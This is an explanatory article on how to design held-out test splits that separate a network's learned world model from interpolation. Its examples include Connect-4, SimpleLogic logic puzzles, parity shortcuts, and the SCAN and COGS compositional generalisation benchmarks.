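# Designing held-out splits that can distinguish learned world models from interpolation in synthetic tasks

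## World models, interpolation and what a test split can show

A held-out split is the part of a dataset that researchers keep back during training and use afterwards to test the model. They usually use it to estimate how often the model will be wrong on new data. Researchers who train small neural networks on board games, arithmetic or simulated planets also want to know whether a network has a world model, meaning it has learned the process that produced the data, or interpolates, meaning it predicts each new case from its resemblance to old ones. Either kind of network can score near 100%, and whether the score distinguishes them depends on which examples the researchers held back.

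These tasks are synthetic, meaning that a known program, the generator, produces every example and the true rule is available for checking. One of the simplest is cumulative Connect-4, which Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players take turns dropping disks into a grid with seven columns and n rows until it is full. There is no winner, and the only illegal move is to pick a full column. A game is a list of column numbers, and the generator's state is the number of disks in each column. Given the moves so far, a model has to name a legal next move.

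When n is 1,000, a model that keeps the seven counts and names a column with room in it is always right on a random split, where the test games are sampled at random from the same pool as the training games. A model that stores the training games, finds the one most like the current game and copies the move that came next is nearly always right too, because a column is legal until it fills up and few boards have a full column. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 disks, so if every board counts equally, the chance that none of the seven is full is (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%. Vafa and colleagues make the same point with a simpler model, which picks a column uniformly at random regardless of the earlier moves and still offers a legal move in more than 99% of states.

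A structured split withholds a whole region of cases instead of a random sample. Suppose the training games all stop before column 4 fills, though other columns do fill, and the test asks whether column 4 is open once it holds 1,000 disks. Column 4 was open in every game the copier has stored, so the copier answers yes and is wrong every time. The counter, if it applies one rule to all seven columns, answers no. The scores are now 0% and 100%. (Whether the training games really entitled the counter to that answer is less obvious than it looks.)

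### What counts as a world model

The most careful definition so far comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* Start with the world itself, $w$, here a game in progress. An observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the input that the network receives, the list of moves. Cut the network at some layer, so that $f_1$ carries the input to the activations at that layer (the numbers the network has computed by then) and $f_2$ carries those on to the output. The network contains a world model if two routes from the world to a simplified description of it agree:

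$$\varphi(w) = g(f_1(\alpha(w)))$$

On the left, $\varphi$ describes the world directly, for example by counting the disks in each column. On the right, the network receives only the moves, and $g$ reads the counts off its activations. Both $\varphi$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions fixed in advance. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because a complicated enough $g$ could work out the board by itself, and recovering the board would then reveal little about the network.

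In experiments, $g$ is a probe: a small classifier, often linear, that the researcher trains to predict some variable of the generator from the network's activations. Two further conditions keep a successful probe from being trivial. Li and colleagues count a world model as "learned" only if no comparably simple function can read it directly from the input. The column counts fail this condition. If each move is encoded as seven numbers, with a 1 for the chosen column and 0 for the rest, a column's count is a sum of inputs, which a linear probe could compute without the network. Li and colleagues also count a world model as "emergent" only if no simple function can read it from the output. The list of full columns fails this, because it can be read from the output of a model that gives all the legal moves. Cumulative Connect-4 is therefore a poor task for finding a world model, though it is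 useful for showing how a score can mislead.

A representation can also satisfy all this without the network using it. The network might hold the board in one part of its activations and compute its output from another. Researchers check this with an intervention, in which they edit the activations so that the probe reads a different state and see whether the output changes as that state would require. Li and colleagues recall a network, trained to continue Amazon reviews character by character, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's mood. Fixing the neuron at one gave positive continuations, and fixing it at zero gave negative ones. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that several different descriptions of the state may be readable from the same activations, and that a standard probe cannot show which of them the network uses.

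The definition deliberately leaves out accuracy. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe board by looking up move sequences in a table, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. Vafa and colleagues (2024), however, define recovery by behaviour alone. Under their definition, a sequence model recovers the generator's rules if the sequences it can produce are exactly the legal ones. They prove that getting the legal next moves exactly right after every sequence is enough for this, and use Connect-4 to show that a model that gets them nearly right can still be far from recovering the rules. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, ask instead whether a representation recovers the hidden variables that generated the data, up to some simple transformation.

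From here on, "world model" means an internal representation of the generator's state or rules that the network uses to compute its predictions. This is slightly wider than the definition of Li and colleagues, which covers states and leaves the effects of actions to future work. World models also come in degrees. Li and colleagues expect the equations to hold only approximately in real networks, and think it possible that many networks combine a partial world model with various heuristics.

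### Four uses of one word

"Interpolation" is a more ambiguous term. Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the debate over whether networks interpolate or extrapolate has become a proxy for the debate over whether they understand anything, and that a lack of shared terms has confused the interpolation debate. The word is used in at least four senses.

In statistics, a method interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, $\hat f(x_i) = y_i$ for all $i$. *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) describes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new point the label of the closest training point, as one of the oldest such methods. Interpolation in this sense depends only on how a method fits the training set, so a lookup table and a network with a flawless world model both interpolate.

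In the geometric sense, a model interpolates when the test point falls inside the convex hull of the training points. The hull is the smallest convex region containing those points; for dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched round them. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that this practically never happens above about 100 dimensions. They cite a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball, the chance that a new point lands inside the hull goes to 0 as $d$ grows if the number of training points is below $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 1 if it is above. For $d = 100$, that threshold is about 11 trillion points. They also found that test points rarely fall inside the hull of a network's internal representations. When they kept only 30 randomly chosen coordinates of a pretrained image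 classifier's 512-dimensional representation, just 14% of test images of handwritten digits and 1% of ImageNet photographs fell inside the hull. Since such classifiers work well, they conclude that hull membership is a poor indicator of how well a model generalises.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that they had measured in the wrong space. He used an autoencoder, a second network that compresses activations through a narrow layer and then reconstructs them. It could reduce the last hidden layer of several image classifiers to eight or even four dimensions without hurting their accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all test points lay inside the hull. With 16 dimensions, about half did, so test points inside and outside the hull could be compared. Distance to the nearest training point predicted whether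 the classifier was right, and hull membership added little reliable information.

The geometric sense of interpolation is nearly useless for synthetic tasks, whoever is right about images. The inputs are mostly strings of bits or symbols, which sit at the corners of a high-dimensional cube, and no corner lies inside the convex hull of the others (Balestriero and colleagues use this example). Every unseen input therefore counts as extrapolation, including those the Connect-4 copier gets right.

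The remaining meaning of interpolation is the copier's own method, predicting from nearby cases. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, uses the word for predicting new cases from their similarity to training examples. Nearest neighbour does this, and so does kernel regression, which combines many training answers and gives more weight to closer ones. Such methods need a measure of similarity. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) expresses a trained network's prediction in terms of contributions tied to its training examples, but the similarity in that formula depends on features the network learns during training. If any measure is allowed, any correct prediction can count as interpolation. Gray concedes that one could design by hand a representation that places a withheld case next to cases with the right answer, but notes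 that building it would require already knowing that answer. The claim that a model "only interpolates" can therefore be tested only after the similarity measure has been specified.

The fourth meaning is swapping equivalent fragments, which Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Suppose training contains three examples: ABE gives 5, CDE gives 5, and ABG gives 7. AB and CD give the same result before E, so a learner may treat them as interchangeable and predict 7 for the unseen string CDG. Chang and colleagues define the coverage of the training data as the set of inputs that chains of such swaps can reach from it. A nearest-neighbour method that counts differing symbols would instead pick CDE as the closest example to CDG and predict 5. A split that one of these methods fails can therefore still be solved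 by the other.

From here on, "interpolation" means predicting from similarity to training examples. We name the similarity measure each time, counting fragment swapping as one, and do not use the convex hull again. A model "fits the training data" if it reproduces its training answers exactly.

### Two requirements on a split

A test split can distinguish a learned world model from interpolation only if interpolation would give wrong answers on the test cases and the training data determine the right ones.

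A random split can't distinguish a world model from interpolation, because a model that interpolates can also score well on it. Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a software library for building harder splits, show how much scores can depend on the split. They trained the same kind of classifier on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents. It scored 98% on a random split and between 59% and 91% on five splits that deliberately made the test points unlike the training points. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a test set chosen completely at random only checks performance on the training distribution, where many different predictors may do equally well. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) cites earlier experiments in which models that differed only in their random seed scored similarly on familiar data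 but very differently on unfamiliar data.

A test set that is very different from the training set does not necessarily distinguish a world model from interpolation. On SST-2, a collection of sentences labelled positive or negative, one of Larson and Shah's methods produced training and test sets so different that a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, yet the sentiment model's accuracy did not drop. The method had mostly separated short sentences from long ones, and the model was about equally good at both. The difference between the sets matters only where it makes interpolation give wrong answers. Running an interpolation method on the same split, as an interpolation baseline, shows whether it does.

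The requirement on the training data is easier to overlook. Take two bits, each 1 or −1, and let $x_1$ be 1 in every training example.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Rule A: $x_2$ | Rule B: $x_1 x_2$ | Seen in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | no |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | no |

The rules agree on every training example and disagree on every test example, so no learner can tell from the training data which one the generator used. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form. If bit $x_i$ is always 1 in training and $f$ is the true rule, then $f(x) + (1 - x_i)\Delta(x)$ fits the training data just as well for any function $\Delta$, because the added term is zero on every training example. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and $\Delta = x_2$, the sum is $x_2$.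 Networks often learn the rule with fewer bits multiplied together (the minimum-degree interpolator), but a score on the lower half of the table then measures that tendency. The same network scores well if the experimenter wrote rule A into the generator and badly if the experimenter wrote rule B.

One more training example, with $x_1 = -1$, would be enough to choose between rules A and B. A restriction on the candidate rules can also decide between them. Suppose we assume beforehand that swapping the two bits never changes the answer. Training showed that (1, −1) gives −1, so (−1, 1) must also give −1, which rules out A. But the answer for (−1, −1), in the same test split, is still undetermined, because swapping its bits gives the same input.

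Generalizing from training data always requires some restriction on the possible functions. Vafa and colleagues (2025) build on the no-free-lunch theorem. Loosely, if any function could have produced the data, no learning algorithm does better on average than any other. They treat a world model as a restriction on which functions are possible. In the column 4 test, "a column closes at 1,000 disks" and "every column except 4 closes at 1,000 disks" both fit the training games. The training games therefore justify the counter's predictions, which scored 100%, only if the candidate rules treat all columns alike. That assumption is sensible, but the experimenter still has to state it.

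The two requirements conflict because, as test cases move further from training, similarity is more likely to mislead but the data are less likely to determine the answer. Gray's experiment shows that a split can meet both. It hides one entry of a rule for updating rows of cells, chosen so that every closely similar entry has the opposite answer, and similarity-based predictors score 0%. A check with a separate equation solver confirmed that training sequences covering one update leave the hidden entry undetermined, while sequences covering two updates determine it completely.

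### Why passing and failing are not mirror images

Let $p$ be the chance that a network with a world model passes a test, and $q$ the chance that an interpolating network does. A pass multiplies the odds in favour of the world model by $p/q$, and a failure multiplies them by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. On a random split, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 1, so a pass multiplies the odds by about 1 and is almost no evidence. For example, if a structured split had $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.01$, a pass would multiply the odds by 60, while a failure would only multiply them by about 0.4.

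The 0.6 figure is probably not too pessimistic for a network that has the world model. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, distinguish competence, what a system can compute under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on the test, and collect ways performance can fall short of competence. The most relevant example is small networks trained to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Partway through training, such a network already contained a general circuit for the addition but still did badly on test cases, because answers it had memorised earlier interfered with the circuit's output. Its test score improved only after further training removed the memorised answers. In another example, a language model that refines its internal state in repeated steps got a sentence-completion problem wrong after a few steps and right after more. *Agentic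 Large Language Models* (2026) likewise cautions that a single success or failure does not settle whether a system has a capacity. If the training data never determined the answer, a failure is no evidence that the capacity is missing.

A pass is stronger evidence, but only against the rival that supplied $q$. A correct answer on CDG is evidence against nearest neighbour, but the network may still be swapping fragments. Zhang and colleagues contrast a "flat" solution, which goes directly from input to answer, with a "hierarchical" one, which computes the generator's hidden variables on the way. Where the two give the same answers, no choice of test cases can distinguish them by task performance. Withholding data still helps, because a table that a network fills in during training can hold only the entries that training supplied, whereas the tic-tac-toe programmer could type in all of them.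 Testing whether the network used the generator's state to reach the right answer takes probes and interventions, and probes need their own held-out splits.

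## Logic puzzles drawn from two generators

A test can distinguish a world model from interpolation without withholding any kind of example. Suppose two generators can produce exactly the same puzzles, but with different frequencies. The right answer to a puzzle does not depend on which generator produced it, so a network that works out the answer should do about equally well on both, while a network that has learned regularities of one generator may do worse on the other. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) ran this test on logic puzzles in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, after other researchers had reported near-perfect scores on similar problems and concluded that networks can learn to reason.

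Each puzzle in the SimpleLogic task has facts, if-then rules and a query. For example, a puzzle might state that Alice is tall and kind, that if she is tall and kind then she is brave, and that if she is brave then she is lucky, and ask whether she is lucky. The answer is true if the query follows from the facts and rules, and false otherwise. Forward chaining always finds the answer by adding the conclusion of every rule whose conditions are all known, and repeating until nothing new appears. In this example, "lucky" appears in the second round, so the puzzle has depth 2. The real puzzles use 5 to 30 adjectives and up to four times as many rules, and have depths from 0 to 6.

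The network was BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues set the weights of one version by hand, and it solved every puzzle up to depth 10, so a lack of capacity could not explain a failure after training.

Drawing puzzles uniformly from the whole space would be useless, because more than 99.99% of them would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules. The rule-first generator ("Rule-Priority" in the paper) instead picks the numbers of adjectives, facts and rules, fills them in at random, and computes the answer by forward chaining. The label-first generator ("Label-Priority") decides at random which adjectives are true and then draws facts and rules that agree with those decisions. Either can produce any SimpleLogic puzzle. The researchers drew 560,000 puzzles from each, equally many at every depth, and trained one BERT on each set and another on a mixture.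 These are the percentages of right answers by depth:

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Rule-first | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Label-first | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
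| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |

At depth 6, the rule-first network's accuracy fell from 95.5% on its own generator to 57.3% on the other, where chance is 50%. The label-first network did worse on two-step puzzles than on six-step ones, although a network that carries out the steps should do better on the shorter puzzles. Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson (2024) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning in Transformers* and found the same pattern. They noticed that the correct answer is more often false as depth grows, and that one of their label-first networks answered false too often on deep puzzles. A bias like this could explain why accuracy rose with depth.

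The network trained on both generators scored 55.2% at depth 6 after Zhang and colleagues changed the label-first generator slightly so that queries had more alternative proofs. Before this test, training on both generators had appeared to fix the problem.

These failures are stronger evidence than a failed test usually is. The test puzzles had the same vocabulary, format and range of sizes as the training puzzles, and the networks did well on depth-6 puzzles from the generator they were trained on. A network that had learned forward chaining would probably not do so badly on the test puzzles.

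### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule can make a query provable but cannot make a provable one unprovable. If a generator draws rules at random, puzzles with many rules therefore tend to have true answers. For example, if a puzzle has three adjectives, A, B and C, with A as the only fact and C as the query, there are six possible rules with a single condition: A→B, A→C, B→A, B→C, C→A and C→B. C is true if the puzzle contains A→C, or both A→B and B→C.

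| Number of rules | Possible rule sets | Sets that make C true | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 15 | 6 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 13 | 65% |
| 4 | 15 | 13 | 87% |

Suppose a rule-first generator uses each number of rules equally often. A network that answers true whenever there are at least three rules, without reading them, is right 74% of the time. A label-first generator instead tosses a coin to decide whether C is true, then picks a rule set of the chosen size that gives that answer. It can produce the same 56 puzzles, but half the answers are true at every size, so the same network's accuracy drops to 50%. The network interpolates between puzzles with similar numbers of rules.

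In the real rule-first data, the answer was true for 49.9% of puzzles with 38 rules and 92.7% of puzzles with 80. The number of rules also predicts the answer in the real label-first data, but the relationship is different, so a network that has learned it from one generator misjudges puzzles from the other.

To check that BERT used the number of rules to predict answers, Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of the rule-first data, in which half the answers were true at each number of rules up to 80. The original rule-first network scored 88.3% on balanced puzzles of depth 6, down from 95.5% on the unbalanced ones. A network trained on the balanced data scored 94.4% on the balanced puzzles and 68.1% on label-first puzzles of the same depth, where the original network had scored 57.3%. Balancing the number of rules therefore reduced the gap between rule-first and label-first scores,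 but most of it remained.

They argue that removing all such features is infeasible. If a share $p$ of the puzzles with some feature have true answers, balancing true and false answers by discarding puzzles requires starting with $1/(2(1-p))$ times as many puzzles to end up with a dataset of the same size. Among puzzles with 15 facts, 90.8% have true answers, so the factor is about 5.5. Fixing the average length of the rules as well raises it to 20, and also fixing the number of rules at 58 raises it to about 56.

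Puzzles can also be edited instead of discarded. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, changed rule-first puzzles just enough to reverse their answers while keeping their overall statistics nearly the same. Adding the edited puzzles reduced the correlation between the number of rules and the answer from 0.277 to 0.019. But they also found that the earlier balancing had missed a feature. Puzzles with false answers tended to need few rounds of forward chaining before nothing new could be derived. They balanced this feature too, and acknowledge that more complex ones remain.

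The networks were trained on rule-first puzzles and tested on label-first ones. The edited puzzles added about 7 percentage points up to depth 6, but only when the networks were also trained to write out proofs. With 128 layers instead of 8, networks that answered directly did as well as networks that wrote out the proof first, except at depths beyond those in training, where the proof-writing networks still did better. A probe also identified which adjectives were provable, including the intermediate ones, more reliably in the deeper networks. This is the state a world model of the puzzle would contain, though the probe does not show that the network uses it.

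Enström and colleagues gave the network the smaller job of choosing one applicable rule at a time, while a conventional program applied the rule and rewrote the puzzle. Accuracy was at least 99.8% for every pairing of training and test generator. Because the program kept track of what had been proved, this result is little evidence that a network can hold that state internally.

### What a pass rules out

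Good accuracy on the second generator rules out only the shortcuts that are less accurate there. In the three-adjective puzzle, a network might answer true whenever some rule has C as its conclusion, without checking the rule's condition. It would be right 85% of the time on the rule-first generator and 82% on the label-first one, so switching generators would barely lower its accuracy, although the same switch exposes the rule-counter.

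Some networks do remain accurate when the generator is swapped. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes transformers, the same type of network as BERT, each trained to search graphs from one of three generators. The one whose training generator spread the required search distance evenly was nearly perfect on graphs from all three. Yet a network trained this way on distances up to 12 succeeded at 13 and 14 but failed at longer distances, so success across generators did not show that it had learned a general search procedure.

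*Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that good results on a few chosen distributions do not guarantee good results on the next. It is also not enough for the training generator to be able to produce every input. Suppose the task is to decide whether the first of two random 50-digit binary numbers is at least as large as the second. The rule "strictly larger" gives the same answer unless the numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10¹⁵ pairs. Any realistic training set will therefore leave the answer for equal numbers undetermined, even though every pair was equally likely to appear. SimpleLogic may have a milder form of this problem if the rule-first generator very rarely produces the kinds of puzzle typical of the label-first one.

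### Test sets where the shortcut is wrong

A designer who suspects a shortcut can choose test cases where it fails. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers to predict which pairs of nodes in a random graph are connected by a path. The networks got nearly every new random graph entirely right, but almost none of the graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The suspected shortcut was to treat two nodes as connected if both had many links. A proof for a simplified transformer shows that two layers are enough for paths of up to nine steps, the longest in these chains. Restricting the training generator to graphs whose paths the network could follow led it to learn the general method.

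Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, used a test set on which a shortcut always gives the wrong answer. Their networks read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and say whether the sum is odd or even. The shortcut is to answer with the parity of the largest number. For 3, 8, 15, 2 and 6, the sum is 34, so the right answer is even, but the shortcut gives odd. In training, the shortcut was right for a chosen share of examples. On the test set, a network that follows the shortcut scores 0%, one that guesses scores about 50%, and one that has learned the sum scores 100%. One-layer networks trained with the shortcut right at least 70% of the time averaged between 1% and 20%, which is much clearer evidence of the shortcut than a score near 50% would be.

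The two-layer results complicate the advice to balance the training data. None of 30 runs of a two-layer network with two attention heads reached 100% when the shortcut was right in half the training examples, and so carried no information, but 23 runs did when it was right in 90%. Chou and Hoang suggest that a network soon fits the examples that agree with the shortcut and then learns mostly from the exceptions. Their measurements are consistent with this but do not establish the cause. Imbalance helped two-layer networks in all four of their tasks, though a one-layer network did best in one.

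Their criterion for success was generous, because a run counted if it reached 100% at any check during training. With a stronger penalty on large weights, 21 of 30 runs qualified, but 15 of those later fell back to nearly following the shortcut. This kind of test set also needs a companion set on which the shortcut is always right, because a network that reversed the shortcut would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. The two-layer networks trained at 90% averaged about 99% on the companion set, so they were not just reversing the shortcut.

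### Withholding length and structure separately

Changing the frequencies leaves every kind of puzzle in training. In *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, Valle and Reid (2026) withheld some kinds altogether, as language benchmarks do with long sentences, and tested length separately from structure. In one task, a transformer with about a million parameters reads a string of correctly nested brackets and has to give the opening brackets on the path to the most deeply nested pair. After training only on strings of 32 pairs with depth 16, it was right on 99.8% of new strings of that kind, 34.9% of strings with the same depth but other lengths, and 0.0% of strings with other depths.

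The 0.0% at other depths is weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because every training answer had exactly 16 brackets. The rules "give the path to the deepest pair" and "give a path of 16 brackets" could therefore fit the training data equally well, and a network that learned the second would fail at every other depth. The 34.9% on new lengths is the clearer failure, because both rules give the same answers there.

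Training on a range of depths helped a great deal. The network scored 80.5% on the withheld depths when they were a block in the middle of the range, and 50.9% when they were the greatest depths. Valle and Reid then trained networks to write out a reasoning trace before answering, in which each step deletes brackets that cannot belong to the answer. This raised the scores to 98.0% and 66.7%. Replacing the steps with dots cut them to 4.3% and 0.0%, so the gain came from the content of the traces rather than the extra room for computation.

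Traces lowered the score from 39.6% to 21.6% when the shallowest depths were withheld. Shallow strings need more deletion steps than any string in training. More than half of the right answers in that case followed an invalid trace, so the network must often have reached them without following the steps it wrote. Valle and Reid chose when to stop each run by its accuracy on a separate group of withheld depths. This favours networks that generalise, so the failures at extreme depths are stronger evidence and the successes in the middle are somewhat weaker evidence.

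## SCAN and COGS: withholding words, lengths and structures

Years before the bracket experiments, language researchers withheld words, lengths and structures to test whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. Lake and Baroni (*Generalization without Systematicity*, 2017) did this with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a small grammar generates from 13 words. Each command has exactly one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK, which means two left turns to face backwards, a jump and three steps. "Around" repeats the action after each of four turns, so "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times.

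They trained 180 configurations of recurrent network, a type that reads a sequence one word at a time, on four splits. The best configuration overall was an LSTM, a recurrent network with a built-in memory. It scored as follows:

| Split | What training lacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A random 20% of commands | 99.7% |
| Length | Commands that need more than 22 actions | 13.8% |
| "Turn left" | Commands that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.0% |
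| "Jump" | Commands that combine "jump" with other words | 0.08% |

No configuration averaged more than 20.8% on the length split or 1.2% on "jump".

The random split requires little generalization. Many commands consist of two simpler ones joined by "and" or "after". Even when training contained only 2% of all commands, it included every simple command used in the test, eight times on average. The network scored 54% with 2% of the commands and 93% with 4%, and it could have reached these scores by joining halves it had seen in training.

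On the length split, the networks failed partly because they ended their outputs at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni forced them to produce the right number of actions, the best accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. Even then, accuracy was 96% for sequences of 24 actions but only 23% for sequences of 48.

The network probably did better on "turn left" than on "jump" because the action LTURN appears in the answers to many other training commands, such as "walk left", whereas JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". Even the 90% on "turn left" does not seem to come from a general rule. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, the network correctly answered "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

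### The dispute over "jump"

Lake and Baroni argue that the training data contains enough evidence to learn the rules. It shows what "twice" does to "walk", "run" and "look", and what "jump" means alone, so a learner that has extracted the rule "do x twice" should be able to apply it to "jump". People readily do this with an invented verb such as "dax".

*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that the networks fail because they have memorised real biases in the training set, such as the fact that "jump" never combines with anything. Lake and Baroni partly concede this, since a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking.

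By the determined-answer requirement, the second side is right if we consider only the data. A rule that repeats the action for "twice" whatever the verb fits every training command, but so does a rule that differs only in giving a single JUMP for "jump twice". To exclude the second rule, we have to assume something like "all words that can form a command by themselves combine in the same way". "Walk", "run" and "look" are the only other such words in SCAN, and they behave identically, so this assumption fixes the answer. The assumption is reasonable, but no training command tests it, and SCAN's verbs do not all behave alike. For example, "walk around left" alternates turns with steps, while "turn around left" is just four turns.

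The 0.08% is therefore weak evidence that the network cannot combine words. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of commands by cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, but the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula, Baroni and Lake, 2018) describes the failure as more a problem of learning a new word quickly than strictly one of composition.

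Lake and Baroni ran a more informative follow-up experiment, in which they added some combined "jump" commands to training. These gave the network direct evidence that "jump" combines as "walk" does. A learner with general rules should have needed very few of them, but the best network for this split scored 38.3% with eight, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

Passing the "jump" test would also not rule out a form of interpolation. A network that represented "jump" and "walk" similarly could answer by analogy with "walk", without a general rule for "twice". Swapping equivalent fragments, as Chang and colleagues define it, would not be enough to pass, because replacing "walk" with "jump" always changes the correct answer.

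### New combinations of well-known words

Loula and colleagues avoided the new-word problem by withholding combinations of words that all occur often in training. They used the same LSTM on four further splits, in which "verb" stands for "jump", "walk", "run" or "look":

| Withheld phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "jump around right" | 98.4% |
| verb + "opposite right" | 47.6% |
| verb + "right" | 23.5% |
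| verb + "around right" | 2.5% |

The network had no trouble with "jump around right" after seeing "around right" with the other three verbs. It almost always failed on "around right" commands when it had seen "around" and "right" often but never together after a verb. Length cannot fully explain the failures, because the network also did badly on "jump right", which is shorter than many of its training commands.

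The "around right" split comes closer than the "jump" split to meeting both requirements. A copier that picked the training command sharing the most words with "walk around right" would pick "walk around left" or "walk right", and either gives the wrong actions. The correct answer follows if left and right are mirror images, as they are in four other pairs of phrases in the training data. Extending this to the fifth pair is still an assumption, but the evidence for it is much better than the evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk".

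Adding examples of "around right" with just one verb was enough for almost perfect accuracy on "jump around right", but it took many examples. Accuracy was about 70% with 64 examples and peaked with 512. Loula and colleagues conclude that the network accumulates evidence for particular cases instead of inferring the general rule.

High scores on SCAN may not show strong generalization either. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that the dataset does not necessarily test for it. SCAN's grammar also covers very little of English.

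### COGS and the gap between words and structures

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, built a test with more realistic sentences. The network has to translate each sentence into a logical form, a formula that records who did what. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes:

`*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2,x1) AND eat.theme(x2,x4)`

The asterisk stands for "the", and each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero. An answer is correct only if every symbol matches.

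COGS has 24,155 training examples and 21 types of generalization test, with 1,000 examples of each. Eighteen types are lexical, meaning they put a known word into a known structure in which that word has not appeared before. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training once, as a subject, and the test uses it as an object. The other three are structural. In one, phrases such as "on the plate" describe only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") but describe subjects in the test ("The cake on the table burned"). The other two nest clauses or descriptive phrases at depths of 3 to 12, while training stops at a depth of 2.

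Networks scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the kinds they were trained on. On the generalization tests, transformers averaged 35%, and two kinds of LSTM averaged 32% and 16%. Nearly all their correct answers came from the lexical tests, and they scored at or near zero on the structural ones.

Later overall scores on COGS are easy to misread because 18 of the 21 types are lexical. A network that got every lexical case right and every structural case wrong would score 85.7%. *Learning to Generalize Compositionally by Transferring Across Semantic Parsing Tasks* (Zhu, Shaw and colleagues, 2021) reported the two parts separately for T5, a transformer pretrained on web text. T5 scored 93.7% on lexical cases and 2.5% on structural cases, which works out to about 81% overall.

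A network could also pass the lexical tests by interpolation, matching a test sentence to a training sentence with the same structure and putting in the new noun. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes lexical generalization in COGS as learning to fill fixed templates. The structural tests rule out this strategy because training contains no matching template.

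But the structural tests do badly on the other requirement. The training sentences fit both the rule that a phrase can describe any noun and the rule that it can describe only an object. Kim and Linzen defend the test by arguing that children learn the general rule, even though they probably do not hear such phrases in every position. In *ReCOGS*, Wu, Manning and Potts (2023) reply that languages often treat subjects and objects differently, so a learner could reasonably infer the narrower rule. They suggest that the test is arguably not "fair" in the sense Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2019, which requires the training data to be sufficient to support the generalization.

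In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) compared a COGS task that networks usually solve with one on which they make no progress. They argue that the training data support the easy task well but leave the hard task's target ambiguous or even contradict it. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) holds that all three structural tasks are unfair in Geiger's sense, but still reasonable for assessing models, since people easily understand sentences with unfamiliar structures.

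Both points seem right. The rule "nesting stops at depth 2" fits the training data as well as "nesting can continue", so a score near zero shows only that, of the rules that fit the data, the network learned a different one than people would.

### How stopping rules and position encodings changed the scores

Part of the original gap came from the training procedure. Kim and Linzen stopped training once the error on familiar kinds of sentence had not improved for five checks in a row. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, found that this was much too early, because accuracy on the generalization tests was still rising. Removing the stopping rule alone raised the transformer's score from 35% to 65%. Rescaling the numerical codes for words and positions, along with a few other changes to the training settings, raised it to 81%. With the original settings, changing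 the random seed from 1 to 2 cut the score to 2.5%.

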